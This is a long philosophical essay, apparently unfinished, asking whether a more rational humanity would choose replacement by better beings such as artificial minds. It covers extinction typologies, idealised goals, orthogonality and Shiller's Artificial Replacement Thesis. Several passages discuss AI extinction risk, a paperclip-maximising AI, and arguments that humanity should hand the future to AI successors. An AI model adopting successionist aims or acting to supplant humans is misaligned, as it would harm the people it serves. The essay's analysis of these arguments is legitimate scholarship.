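# Would a more rational humanity choose to be replaced by something better?

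## What the question asks

Existential ethics is the study of whether the end of humanity would be good or bad, and whether bringing it about would be right or wrong. One of its questions is whether people whose goals were consistent, fully informed and carefully thought through would favour a world in which humanity had given way to better beings, or had simply ended. The field is young, and philosophers began to explore the full range of positions only around 2015. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, gives two reasons why the field is so recent: until the nineteenth century most people in the West believed in a "Great Chain of Being" from which no kind of creature could drop out, and most also held a Christian view of history in which humanity could not just disappear.

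The choice is between two worlds that use the same resources. In the first, ten billion humans live much as people in comfortable countries live now. In the second, the land, energy, materials and effort that would have kept those humans alive go to other beings, perhaps artificial minds, whose lives are much better. These beings stay healthy, treat each other well, and have more of whatever else makes a life worth having. Humanity died out without any killing. Each generation had fewer children than the one before, and the last people died of old age. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity ought to prefer the second world. Scarcity matters here because nobody would have to choose if there were enough resources for both populations.

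### The terms

A goal system is everything an agent values for its own sake, plus the weights and rules it uses to rank outcomes. If someone values only friendship and knowledge for their own sake, and would give up a lot of knowledge to keep a friend, their goal system contains those two values and gives friendship more weight.

Most of what people pursue in a day is a means to something else. A patient wants an injection for their health, and would skip it if a pill worked better. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, even if it is also useful, a definition Finneron-Burns takes from the philosopher Johann Frick in *‘Humanity’*. The difference matters because a better means can replace a worse one without loss. If people wanted humanity to continue only because humans produce science and art, successors who produced more of both would do as well or better.

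In a goal system, the rules for how to treat valued things matter as much as the list of those things. Frick observes that people can cherish and protect something without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people want to preserve without wanting more sphinxes. One person might value happy lives in this way, while another treats happiness as a quantity to increase. But Finneron-Burns adds that humanity is more like a forest than a monument, because its members die and it lasts only if new ones keep arriving.

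Impersonal value depends on what an outcome contains, regardless of who or what species is involved. If music makes the world better, then on an impersonal view it does so just as much when machines compose and enjoy it. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, holds a view of this sort: he thinks the complexity that intelligent beings create is good in itself, and his objection to extinction does not depend on preserving biological humans.

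Being partial to humanity means giving humans, or humanity's continuation, weight beyond their impersonal value. The essay *Why I Am Not a Successionist* gives the example of refusing to replace one's family members with smarter, kinder and happier people, and describes a similar feeling about humans in general.

The last two terms concern the value of creating new lives. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of well-being, so new happy beings add value. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten billion humans each have a life worth 5 units, for a total of 50 billion. If the same resources would support ten billion successors at 20 units each, the total would be 200 billion, and the successors' world would be better on this view.

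On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular individuals who exist or will exist anyway. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they make nothing worse, because there is nobody who is worse off. On this view, the difference between 50 and 200 billion doesn't matter, because neither the future humans nor the successors exist in both worlds. The two worlds can be compared only by how things go for the people alive now.

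### What counts as extinction

Two people who agree that humanity should not go extinct may want opposite things, because they may define "humanity" differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include intelligent machines built on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or otherwise, with at least comparable moral status. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that, on such definitions, a machine could wipe out the whole species without causing "human extinction". The question of replacement makes sense only if "humanity" means our species alone, because successors that already counted as humanity could not replace it.

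Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, distinguishes three kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction occurs when *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction occurs when the species dies out and leaves no successors. Normative extinction occurs when the species has successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The third definition contains a value judgement, so people with different values will apply it to different cases.

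| Outcome | Terminal | Final | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and nothing takes their place | Yes | Yes | No, since there are no successors |
| Conscious machines with good lives take over as humans dwindle | Yes | No | No, unless they lack something else that matters |
| Machines with no inner experience take over | Yes | No | Yes, for anyone who thinks successors must be conscious |
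| Descendants change until none of them is *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | Depends on what the descendants have lost |

The question centres on two of these outcomes. One is replacement, in which humanity ends and other beings take over its place and resources. The other is extinction without successors, in which no beings of comparable moral standing follow. Anyone who thinks moral standing requires consciousness would count a world left to machines with no inner experience as the second outcome, whatever those machines did.

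Replacement also covers cases in which a few humans survive, because a token population does not change much. Torres's definition of terminal extinction leaves these cases out. Torres imagines successors who keep people in pens like sheep or in their homes like dogs. Finneron-Burns describes a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, just able to feed themselves and reproduce but unable to rebuild the population, and concludes that humanity has ended even though some humans are still alive.

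Gradual change is a borderline case of replacement. If each generation raises the next, a person who cares about descent may never find a point at which to object, even though the species eventually disappears. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* opposes replacement but distinguishes it from a very gradual improvement of humans. Bostrom thinks that a transformation that took people outside the species "might well be very desirable", depending on what they became. A person who accepts gradual change but rejects fast replacement therefore cares about something other than the biological species, perhaps the line of parents and children.

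In the 2023 article, Torres, who opposes these ideas, accuses a group of overlapping movements in the technology world of indifference to whether *Homo sapiens* survives. The movements include transhumanism, the project of using technology to move beyond present human nature, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Some of the article's quotations support the charge better than others. Shiller does recommend that humanity end, which goes well beyond thinking that the species is not what matters most. Bostrom's remark is conditional, and Toby Ord, another philosopher Torres quotes, says only that preserving humanity forever as it is now might squander its potential.

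### Three families of views

Torres sorts positions on extinction into three families, using a distinction between Going Extinct, the process, and Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. The distinction is roughly like that between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad at least insofar as the process involves suffering or cuts lives short against people's will, which Torres calls the consensus view. People disagree about whether anything else makes extinction good or bad.

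Equivalence theorists add nothing to the consensus view. They hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct is bad, so if everyone freely decided to have no children, nothing bad would have happened. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who holds a person-affecting view, concluded in 1967 that people have no obligation to keep the species going. Finneron-Burns reached a related result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. On this argument, nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if it had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of living people. For equivalence theorists, a peaceful and voluntary ending is acceptable and a violent one is terrible, whether or not humanity has successors. They can permit replacement, but they don't count the quality of the successors' lives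 as a reason to bring it about. Torres holds a version of this view, with some qualifications.

Further-loss theorists think Being Extinct is bad as well. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between the first two, but Parfit thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because only the death of everyone prevents all later generations from existing. Torres draws the disagreement as a graph of badness against deaths. The line rises with the number of deaths, and at 100 per cent it goes flat for an equivalence theorist and jumps for a further-loss theorist. The jump can be very large. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a steady population and hundred-year lifespans.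 Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong in one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

Further-loss theorists can judge an ending with successors differently depending on which loss concerns them. On the total view, the loss is one of well-being, and successors with better lives would more than make up for it, so the reasoning that led Sidgwick to condemn universal childlessness can also support replacement. Torres notes that some views in this family should count as pro-extinctionist when "humanity" means *Homo sapiens* alone. Other theorists regret that humanity would leave work unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, but capable successors could finish that too. It is harder to say whether successors could make up for the losses Samuel Scheffler lists, which include singing,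 family celebrations and jokes. Successors might have their own celebrations, but whether these would compensate for the end of human ones depends on whether Scheffler's reader values celebrations in general or the ones people already have.

Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most of them accept the consensus view and reject any ending that involves killing. Their reasons differ, and so do the implications for successors. Arthur Schopenhauer, though he never explicitly endorsed extinction, thought that existence traps people in cycles of need and boredom. For a pessimist like him, successors who felt need and boredom would carry on what made human life bad, so an ending without successors would be preferable. Torres also describes an empirical pessimism, which rests on the amount of violence, hunger and illness in the world as it is. Someone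 persuaded by this could welcome successors who escaped those conditions. An environmentalist who wants humans gone for the sake of other species would need to know how the successors treated forests and oceans. Shiller, unlike all of these, is motivated by the lives that would come afterwards.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that a more rational humanity would choose replacement contains four smaller claims, and it fails if any one of them fails.

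1. Humans have goals of some kind, G.
2. Idealisation turns G into a revised set of goals, G*.
3. Judged by G*, a world of successors is better than a human world.
4. That ranking still holds once the costs and risks of getting there count as well.

The first step is partly a factual question about people, and its answer affects how much a defender of replacement still has to show. If G contains only total happiness, the case for replacement is mostly made before any idealisation. If G includes an attachment to humans like the attachment people feel to their families, the defender must show that idealisation removes the attachment or that something else outweighs it.

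Idealisation means a specified improvement to an agent's reasoning, such as more facts, consistency or reflection, which a theorist uses to work out what the agent would then want. Two people might oppose artificial successors for different reasons. One believes that machines cannot feel anything. If she learned that some can, she might come to favour the successors without any change in her deepest goals. The other objects that the successors are not his kind. Facts about their inner lives don't address that objection, so the same improvement may not change his view. Idealising humanity also requires a way to combine the results for eight billion people. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

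The third step compares two finished worlds, and the fourth concerns the transition from one to the other. A person might rank the successor world higher and still refuse the transition because it would require coercion or because the successors might turn out to have no experiences. On the invented figures above, suppose that a world of unconscious machines is worth nothing. A believer in the total view who cared only about the expected sum would give up the human world only if the chance that the successors were conscious was greater than one in four, since a quarter of 200 billion is 50 billion.

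In the version where humanity goes extinct without successors, the third step compares the human world with an empty one, and the goals that could favour the empty world are quite different. The four steps don't establish a duty in either version, because they concern which outcome people would prefer. A contractualist, who judges acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject, might accept all four steps and still deny that anyone must act on them.

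### Two other questions

Public discussion of AI and extinction mostly concerns whether a badly designed system would kill people. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked this danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Estimates of the risk vary widely. According to Torres, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, such as extinction, at about one in ten over the next hundred years, while Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 per cent.

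In the standard example, an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. Torres classes the result as terminal extinction without final extinction, because the AI is a successor, and as normative extinction, because its future contains nothing of value. Someone who would welcome better successors has no reason to welcome this one. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper likewise separates the technical problem from the question of aims, since what the designer wants makes no difference without a technical solution. The danger of an accident therefore affects the fourth step but not the third.

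Competition might also displace humans regardless of what anyone wanted. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that thinking machines would supplant biological humans, leaving them "swept away by the tide of cultural change", and said that he reached this conclusion cheerfully. Evidence that this will happen would not show that it is good. Google co-founder Larry Page combined the two claims when he called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but a step can be natural in the sense of likely and still be a disaster. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* relies on the same distinction. It expresses understanding for people who think human extinction is inevitable and take comfort in the survival of AI, but objects to successionism, the view that humanity should willingly hand the future to artificial successors.

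## What greater rationality changes in a set of goals

People use "irrational" for two different faults. A man who wants to go to Rome and carelessly boards the train to Madrid fails at instrumental rationality, which is skill in prediction, planning and choosing means to one's ends. Substantive rationality concerns the ends themselves, so a person can fail at it by wanting something that nobody has reason to want, however skilfully he pursues it. Parfit imagined a man who cares in the ordinary way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that such a man could be an excellent planner. Parfit still considered him irrational, and anyone who agrees believes in substantive rationality.

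Theorists who idealise a person's goals usually remove inconsistencies, add true beliefs, and allow more time to reflect on the goals themselves. Any of these can change what the person does, but they differ in how much they can change what the person values for its own sake.

### Consistency

Suppose a rich woman is writing a will that will help bring about one of three futures. In the first, only humans exist. In the second, humans share the world with successors, and in the third, only successors exist. She prefers the shared world to the human one because many of its inhabitants would have wonderful lives. She prefers the successors' world to the shared one because she expects humans and successors to fight over resources. But she prefers the human world to the successors' world because she can't bear the thought of humanity ending, so her preferences are circular.

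Her lawyer charges $100 for each change to the will. She begins with the human world, then pays to switch to the shared world, then to the successors' world, and then back to the human world. She has spent $300 to end up with the will she started with, and she'd be willing to repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. To escape it, she has to reverse at least one of her three preferences.

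| Preference she reverses | Her new ranking, best first | Does she now favour replacement over the human world? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared over human | Human, successors, shared | No |
| Successors over shared | Shared, human, successors | No |
| Human over successors | Successors, shared, human | Yes |

All three rankings stop the pump. Removing an inconsistency can therefore make someone give up something she valued for its own sake, but it doesn't determine what she must give up.

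Sometimes greater rationality has a more definite effect. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, evidently Yudkowsky, notes that people feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. Experimenters can exploit this to produce circular preferences. Someone might rate the human world at 100 and the successors' world at 150, but refuse the exchange because she counts the loss of the human world double, at 200. If she started in the successors' world, she would also refuse to exchange it for the human one. Her choice depends on where she starts, and if she corrected for that, she would favour the successors. But someone who rates the human world at 200 wherever she starts has no such inconsistency to correct.

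The philosopher Michael Smith also asks for consistency between feeling and action. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he says that a person who is pleased to imagine some state of the world, for what it is in itself, should be disposed to bring it about when she can. This requirement can give people final desires they lacked before. A woman who had never wanted successors might imagine their lives vividly, feel delighted, and start to want them. She might also imagine an Earth with no people, feel dismay, and start to want to prevent it.

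### True beliefs

False beliefs can set people with the same values against each other. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, imagines a planet where politics revolves around which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters believe that driving on the right causes fewer accidents, and the Sinisters believe that driving on the left does. Both parties want fewer accidents because they value human life. If they learned which side was safer, the party that had been wrong would change its policy but not its values.

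Some disagreements about successors probably come from different forecasts. One person may oppose replacement because she expects artificial minds to live in permanent conflict, while another supports it because he expects human civilisation to collapse within a few centuries. Better forecasts could lead them to agree without changing their final values. The commenter on the LessWrong essay gives a similar example, in which a man is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. An AI trying to help him would take a model of how he makes decisions, replace the beliefs in it with accurate ones, and conclude that he wants water. The commenter admits that human decision-making is messy and that it is hard to extract a consistent set of values from it.

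Learning the truth can also change a person's final values when she values something for its own sake because of what she thinks it is like. Suppose she cherishes human beings because she believes only humans can love. If she learned that successors could love too, she would presumably cherish them as well, and humans would lose their special place in her goals. The same discovery need not change the goals of someone who cherishes humans simply because they are her own kind.

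### Longer reflection

The effect of reflecting on the goals themselves is harder to predict. A person needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better than her present one. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows why she may end up keeping the goal she has. He describes an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers switching to preserving ecosystems. While it deliberates, its goal is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. In most situations it will therefore keep its original goal.

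Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that others can trust it to honour a bargain, or drop one that takes up too much memory. It might also have a existing desire to become a different kind of agent, such as one motivated by compassion. This last exception matters most for people, who often wish they wanted different things. Bostrom adds that humans let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Häggström thinks this flexibility may be a symptom of confusion rather than a sign of greater intelligence.

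Yudkowsky (2001) suggests that people acquire their standards as they grow up, when they choose between moralities by looking for consistency, factual accuracy, a lack of obvious bias, and "observer symmetry", among other things. Observer symmetry is roughly the requirement that a moral judgement should not depend on who makes it. Someone who cares a lot about it might conclude that she favours humans only because she is one, and try to stop. Reflection would then have changed one of her final values, but only because she already held a standard that her attachment to humans failed to meet.

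### The Humean position

David Hume called reason "the slave of the passions". On the Humean view, reason can discover facts and find means to ends, but the ends come from desires that reason does not supply. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, gives a more exact version. People have reason to do what they would want after deliberating properly, which means following a procedure that does not rule out any particular desire in advance. Different people may therefore finish the procedure with different desires, and so have different reasons. A Humean has no guarantee that people who deliberated flawlessly would agree about successors.

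Bostrom makes a related claim, the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

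Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits well with Hume's view but doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate an agent without desire, a highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, and he leaves open whether a fully rational agent would need to have particular goals. If he is right, humanity could become much more intelligent in this sense and keep almost any goals it started with. It might still have to give up some of those goals to become fully rational.

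Müller and Cannon, critics of the standard argument for AI risk, object that a machine better than humans in every domain would also have to be better at ethics, and so would realise that it should not kill everyone to win at Go. Häggström replies that the machine could understand that killing people reduces pleasure in the world, or breaks the Ten Commandments, and not care. Ethical knowledge would be sure to change the machine's goals only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that they are all true but thinks it would be imprudent to rule them out.

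Even if all three are true, the content of morality still matters. Häggström notes that if it consists in maximising pleasure, morality would require a superintelligent machine to rearrange as much matter as possible, including human brains, to produce it. He also describes a possibility suggested to him by Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI, that reflection leads agents to one of a limited number of stable goal systems, depending on where they begin. One of these systems could be impartial between humans and successors, while another could favour humans.

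### Positions on which reason constrains ends

Immanuel Kant thought that reason does more than serve our desires. He argued that we can consistently will an action as a universal law only if it treats humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value her own capacity to choose ends, because otherwise she would have no grounds for thinking her choices worth pursuing. Korsgaard concludes that such a person must also value the same capacity in everyone else. Critics doubt this last step, since it seems possible to value one's own capacity without valuing a stranger's. Smith accepts something close to Kant's conclusion but says he doesn't understand the argument well enough to evaluate it.

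In Kantian arguments, "humanity" means the capacity to choose ends, which rational successors would have. A Kantian would therefore have to respect them and consider their interests, even if they were machines. But a duty to respect rational agents who exist does not obviously imply a duty to create them, still less to let our own species end to make room for them.

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) made the bolder claim that all fully rational agents, possible as well as actual, would converge on the same final desires. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident and would not show that pleasure was objectively desirable. Smith expected convergence because good arguments change people's beliefs about what is desirable, and a coherent person's desires change along with those beliefs. He thought that enough good argument would lead everyone to the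 same final desires.

Sobel read Smith as holding that such agreement would be convergence on desires with the same first-person content. If two people each want the larger slice of cake for themselves, their desires match in this sense, although only one can get it. Convergence of this kind need not lead to impartiality. If humans wanted their own kind to continue and successors wanted the same for theirs, the two groups would have converged but would still be competing for the same resources.

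Sobel also borrows a distinction between tastes and ideals from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it, so his dislike is a taste. He opposes cruelty and wants not to be cruel even when he would enjoy it, so his opposition is an ideal. People could be attached to humanity in either way. Someone who treats the attachment as a taste would not mind losing it, while someone who treats it as an ideal would regard losing it as a kind of corruption. Rational agents would fully converge only if they agreed on which preferences are ideals and shared the same ideals, and Sobel doubts that Smith has given good grounds to expect this.

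Smith's evidence was that argument had settled some moral disputes in the past. Sobel replied that much of this agreement came from religious authority, bad reasoning, or the silence of people who were in no position to object. In other cases the two sides already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Better evidence would come from cultures with radically different values that came to agree because of facts and logic, but Smith gave no such examples.

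Thirty years after the book, Smith concedes that his argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist. Each studies the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with different final desires. To show that one had started from better premises, Smith would already need to know what is desirable, which he had hoped to learn from the convergence. The same difficulty would arise if two equally careful thinkers disagreed about whether humans should have special weight.

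Smith now defends a narrower convergence, based on the idea of an ideal agent, someone who reliably does what she has reason to do in any circumstances. Other agents, or her own later self, could get in her way. Smith argues that ideal agents must therefore want every agent to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and must want not to interfere when others use that ability. Beyond this, they may want anything.

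These two desires would cover artificial agents as well as human ones, and they would count against forcing replacement on people who didn't want it. They seem to let each agent decide for herself whether to want humanity to continue. Smith acknowledges that the duties to help and not to interfere are vague, and he doesn't claim to have shown that his account of the ideal agent is the best one.

### Advice from an idealised self

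Even if rational agents in general would not agree, each person might still have an idealised self whose advice she should follow. According to ideal-adviser theories, as Norlin (1995) summarises them, a person's good is roughly what she would choose for her own life if she fully understood, imaginatively as well as intellectually, her situation and the paths open to her. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to people's wishes for the world.

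Some of the trouble comes from asking one adviser to compare very different lives. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) gives the example of a choice between a religious and a secular life, each of which would turn the chooser into a person with different loves and hates. If the adviser has to live both lives to compare them, the order may affect her judgement, which is one of Sobel's objections in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. She might find human company dull after a century among successors, or find the successors cold if she had lived among humans first. The order of arguments could also matter, if the first good one she heard shaped her response to all the later ones. Making her forget each life before she tries the next would remove the effect, but then she would not remember enough to compare them.

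In the LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky replies that having lived a life is not always the best basis for judging it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, and he doesn't want an adviser to take that as a reason to give him some. The adviser should instead judge future experiences by Yudkowsky's current values. This makes the order of experiences less important, but it also makes the advice more conservative, because a person attached to humanity now would judge the successors' world with that attachment still in place.

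Sobel also objects that an adviser who had experienced a nearly perfect existence might look back at her ordinary self and decide that someone so limited would be better off dead. An idealised humanity might take the same view of actual humanity. The LessWrong commenters give two replies. The first is that the adviser should consider how ordinary life feels to the person living it, rather than treat it as a huge loss compared with her own. The second is that she should recommend improving her ordinary self, since a process that could produce the adviser could presumably do this too. If either reply is right, the adviser's low opinion of ordinary life would be a poor reason to want humanity to end.

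Rosati's main objection is that it is unclear why an ordinary person should accept the authority of an adviser so unlike her. Murphy (1999) connects this with Sobel's remark that we value things as we do partly because of the limitations a theorist idealises away. For instance, old friends may matter so much because we don't have time to make many more, and an adviser with endless time might not understand this. Rosati also argues that people can hold ideals about what sort of person to be that conflict with their current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a theory can count those ideals among a person's motives. If that is right, a woman has given her adviser some authority to discount her attachment to humans when she wishes she were less tribal, but not otherwise.

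Sharon Street, who calls her view constructivism, thinks that something is valuable for a person if it follows from the values she already holds, together with the facts. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wanted above all to torture people, would have reason to do it. Many philosophers reject the theory because they find this conclusion so unattractive. If Street is right, a coherent person who values humanity's continuation for its own sake has reason to protect it, while one who values only total well-being has reason to favour better successors.

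### Whether partiality is an error

The case for replacement requires idealisation to remove partiality to humanity as a bias but leave concern for well-being in place. If it removed both, an idealised person would have no reason to care how well the successors lived. The origins of the two attitudes don't help to separate them, since evolution probably explains both why people favour those who are close and similar to them and why they mind pain.

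A preference for humans is often compared to racism and sexism. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, popularised the comparison in the 1970s in defence of animals. In his argument, racists give more weight to the interests of their own race, sexists to those of their own sex, and "speciesists" to those of their own species, although a given amount of pain is equally bad whoever feels it. Some racism rests on false beliefs about people's abilities and would disappear with better information. But nearly everyone would still condemn a racist who had no false beliefs and simply cared less about people with a different skin colour. If his bare preference is a fault, then perhaps a bare preference for humans over successors is one too.

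A Humean can condemn a racist as cruel and try to stop him without thinking that he has made a mistake about facts or logic. If partiality to humanity is wrong in the same way, then defenders of replacement have to argue for an impartial morality, because supposing that people have become more rational isn't enough to show that they would choose to be replaced.

They could answer that the racist makes a mistake similar to indifference to future Tuesdays. Parfit's man cares about his own pain, and pain hurts as much on a Tuesday as on a Wednesday, so he draws a line where nothing that matters to him changes. This is a good reply to someone who claims to care about all suffering but ignores it in machines. It is less effective against someone who cares about humans in particular, because whether the one suffering is human matters to her.

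A basic preference is not an error merely because it is partial. Sobel finds it coherent that his own projects and commitments give reasons to him and not to other people, even if he could rationally have lacked them. He can have a reason to choose the ice cream he likes without the agreement of other rational agents. More seriously, parents can favour their own children without misjudging the worth of other people's. Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the agent's point of view*, examines an apparent tension in Smith's original theory on this point, since Smith wanted universal convergence but also accepted that parents have special reasons of their own. An argument that all partiality is irrational would count against these parents as well as against people who favour humanity.

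The comparison with racism also combines wanting humanity to continue with giving less weight to a successor's pain because it isn't human. A person can have the first attitude without the second. People who speak a dying language may want it to survive without thinking that their own pain matters more than anyone else's. Someone could likewise take the pain of every existing successor as seriously as human pain and still prefer a future with humans in it. If she chose not to create successors, then on a person-affecting view she would have wronged nobody. But the analogy still has some force, because many people would object to a man who wanted his own race to outlast all the others, even if he wished no one any harm. Those who defend attachment to humanity, as Bernard Williams did, need to explain why a species is different from a race.

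### Two consistent agents

Suppose Anna and Ben are comparing the two worlds from the earlier example, where total well-being is 50 billion units for the humans and 200 billion for the successors. They know all the facts about both worlds. Anna counts everyone's well-being equally, while Ben gives human well-being five times as much weight.

| | Value of the human world (billions) | Value of the successors' world (billions) | Preferred world |
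|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 200 | Successors' |
| Ben | 250 | 200 | Human |

Neither Anna nor Ben could be money-pumped, because each gives every world a single value and always prefers the higher one. Ben also takes the successors' well-being into account. He would change his mind if their total well-being rose above 250 billion, and he would agree with Anna if he gave human well-being less than four times the weight of the successors'. He could even count all well-being equally and still prefer the human world if he added 180 billion for the survival of humanity as such, which would make that world worth 230 billion to him.

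Anna and Ben might agree that his values give him reason to protect humanity and that hers give her reason to favour the successors. Sobel points out that rational agents could agree on every claim of this kind and still want completely different things. More reflection wouldn't necessarily bring their goals closer together, since each would judge the other's goals by their own.

If Ben also believed in observer symmetry, he might decide that his extra weight for humans was a bias and give it up. But he could also satisfy observer symmetry with the principle that all beings may favour their own kind, which treats humans and successors alike and lets him keep his ranking. Consistency alone therefore does not settle whether a more rational humanity would choose to be replaced. A defender of replacement who wants to show that Ben ought to agree with Anna needs a separate argument that well-being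 should count equally no matter whose it is.

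## The argument that we ought to make way for beings with better lives

Most people who favour humans over successors still accept duties to people who don't exist yet. Ben, who gives human well-being five times the weight, would presumably think it wrong to wreck the climate for cheap flights, even though most of the victims are unborn. Shiller's case for replacement starts from these duties. It doesn't assume the total view or any other complete theory of value, so it might persuade people who reject Anna's way of counting. The idea is older, and *AI Successors Worth Creating?* credits it to Hans Moravec in 1988 and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in 1994. Shiller turns it into an argument that runs roughly as follows.

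1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way they choose.
2. It will be comparatively easy to build these minds without the vices and frailties of human beings.
3. Artificial beings could therefore have much better lives than humans do.
4. Resources are finite, and those that sustain humans would do more good if they sustained artificial beings.
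5. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. This is the Future Beneficence Principle.
6. Replacement would cost the people alive at the time comparatively little.
7. Therefore, once artificial beings can have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should bring about its own extinction and devote its resources to them. This is the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

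The morally relevant traits include consciousness, creativity, a capacity for happiness and friendship, and free will in whatever sense humans have it. Shiller admits that consciousness is the most controversial of these, and he argues only briefly that artificial beings could have it. If artificial neurons did everything that biological ones do, he says, a being built from them would act as people act, and we would have much the same grounds for thinking it had experiences as we have for thinking animals do.

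He expects successors to escape our vices because evolution selected traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. As a result, people age, want things they can't have, and treat each other cruelly. Engineers starting from scratch would not have to copy these traits, but they might copy some by accident, especially if artificial minds learned how to live from human writing and company. "Comparatively easy" is therefore a generous assumption.

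### From not harming future people to benefiting them

Most choices that affect the distant future also change who will live in it. Suppose a country can either burn its coal or leave it in the ground. The choice affects which jobs people take, where they live and whom they meet, so it also affects which children they have. After two centuries, nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. Say that lives in the coal-burning future are worth 40 units each, and lives in the other future are worth 60. A woman in the coal-burning future can't complain that conservation would have given her a better life, because under conservation she would never have been born. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit examined in 1984.

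Many people nevertheless think it would be wrong to burn the coal. Shiller expresses their view as the Future Nonmaleficence Principle: we should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who those generations will be. He argues that anyone who accepts this duty not to harm should also accept the duty to benefit.

A critic might say that doing harm is worse than allowing a worse outcome. Shiller doubts that this distinction matters. He thinks it gains plausibility from a different one, between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, and neither of his principles concerns intentions.

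The critic could say instead that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but permissible not to raise it. But nobody in the coal example falls from 60 to 40, because those at 60 and those at 40 are different people. The critic can only say that burning coal leads to a lower level of well-being than conservation, which is to say that conservation leads to a higher one. Shiller concludes that if we must not choose the lower level, we should expect to have a matching reason to choose the higher one.

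He also argues that benefits to future people must carry some weight, because nearly every large policy will do both good and harm in the far future. Suppose a dam would bring future people 100 units of benefit and 10 units of harm. If only the harm counted, nobody could justify building it.

This last argument proves less than he needs. Even if harms counted twice as much as benefits, the dam would still be acceptable, at 100 against 20. A person who weighed them this way would have some reason to provide future benefits, but a stronger reason to avoid equal harms. Whether the weaker reason supported replacement would depend on how large the benefits were and what humanity had to give up for them.

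One could also resist the argument by holding that future people are entitled to a decent life but not to the best possible one. Burning the coal would be wrong if it pushed them below a decent level. Ordinary human lives in a comfortable country are above that level, so nobody would have a duty to replace them with excellent ones. But this view gives no grounds for objecting to a generation that reduces its successors' lives from excellent to merely decent for a trivial gain, which many people would condemn.

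A critic could also argue that we may leave history on its existing course but must not divert it for the worse. Shiller replies that when the whole shape of the future depends on our choices, it isn't obvious which course is the existing one. For replacement, though, a fairly natural candidate is that people go on having children, as they always have. It is harder to explain why an existing course should have moral authority. If humanity were already on course to ruin the climate, that would not justify continuing.

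Finally, the argument depends on who belongs to "future generations". Ben can object to burning coal because future humans would be worse off. He would agree that their well-being matters whoever they turn out to be, but this doesn't commit him to treating artificial beings as an equally good alternative. Shiller says it is morally irrelevant that artificial children would be made of silicon. If he is right, Ben has to count them, but the duty not to harm future people doesn't by itself show that he is right. The argument therefore reduces the disagreement between Ben and Anna but doesn't resolve it.

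### What the thesis asks people to do

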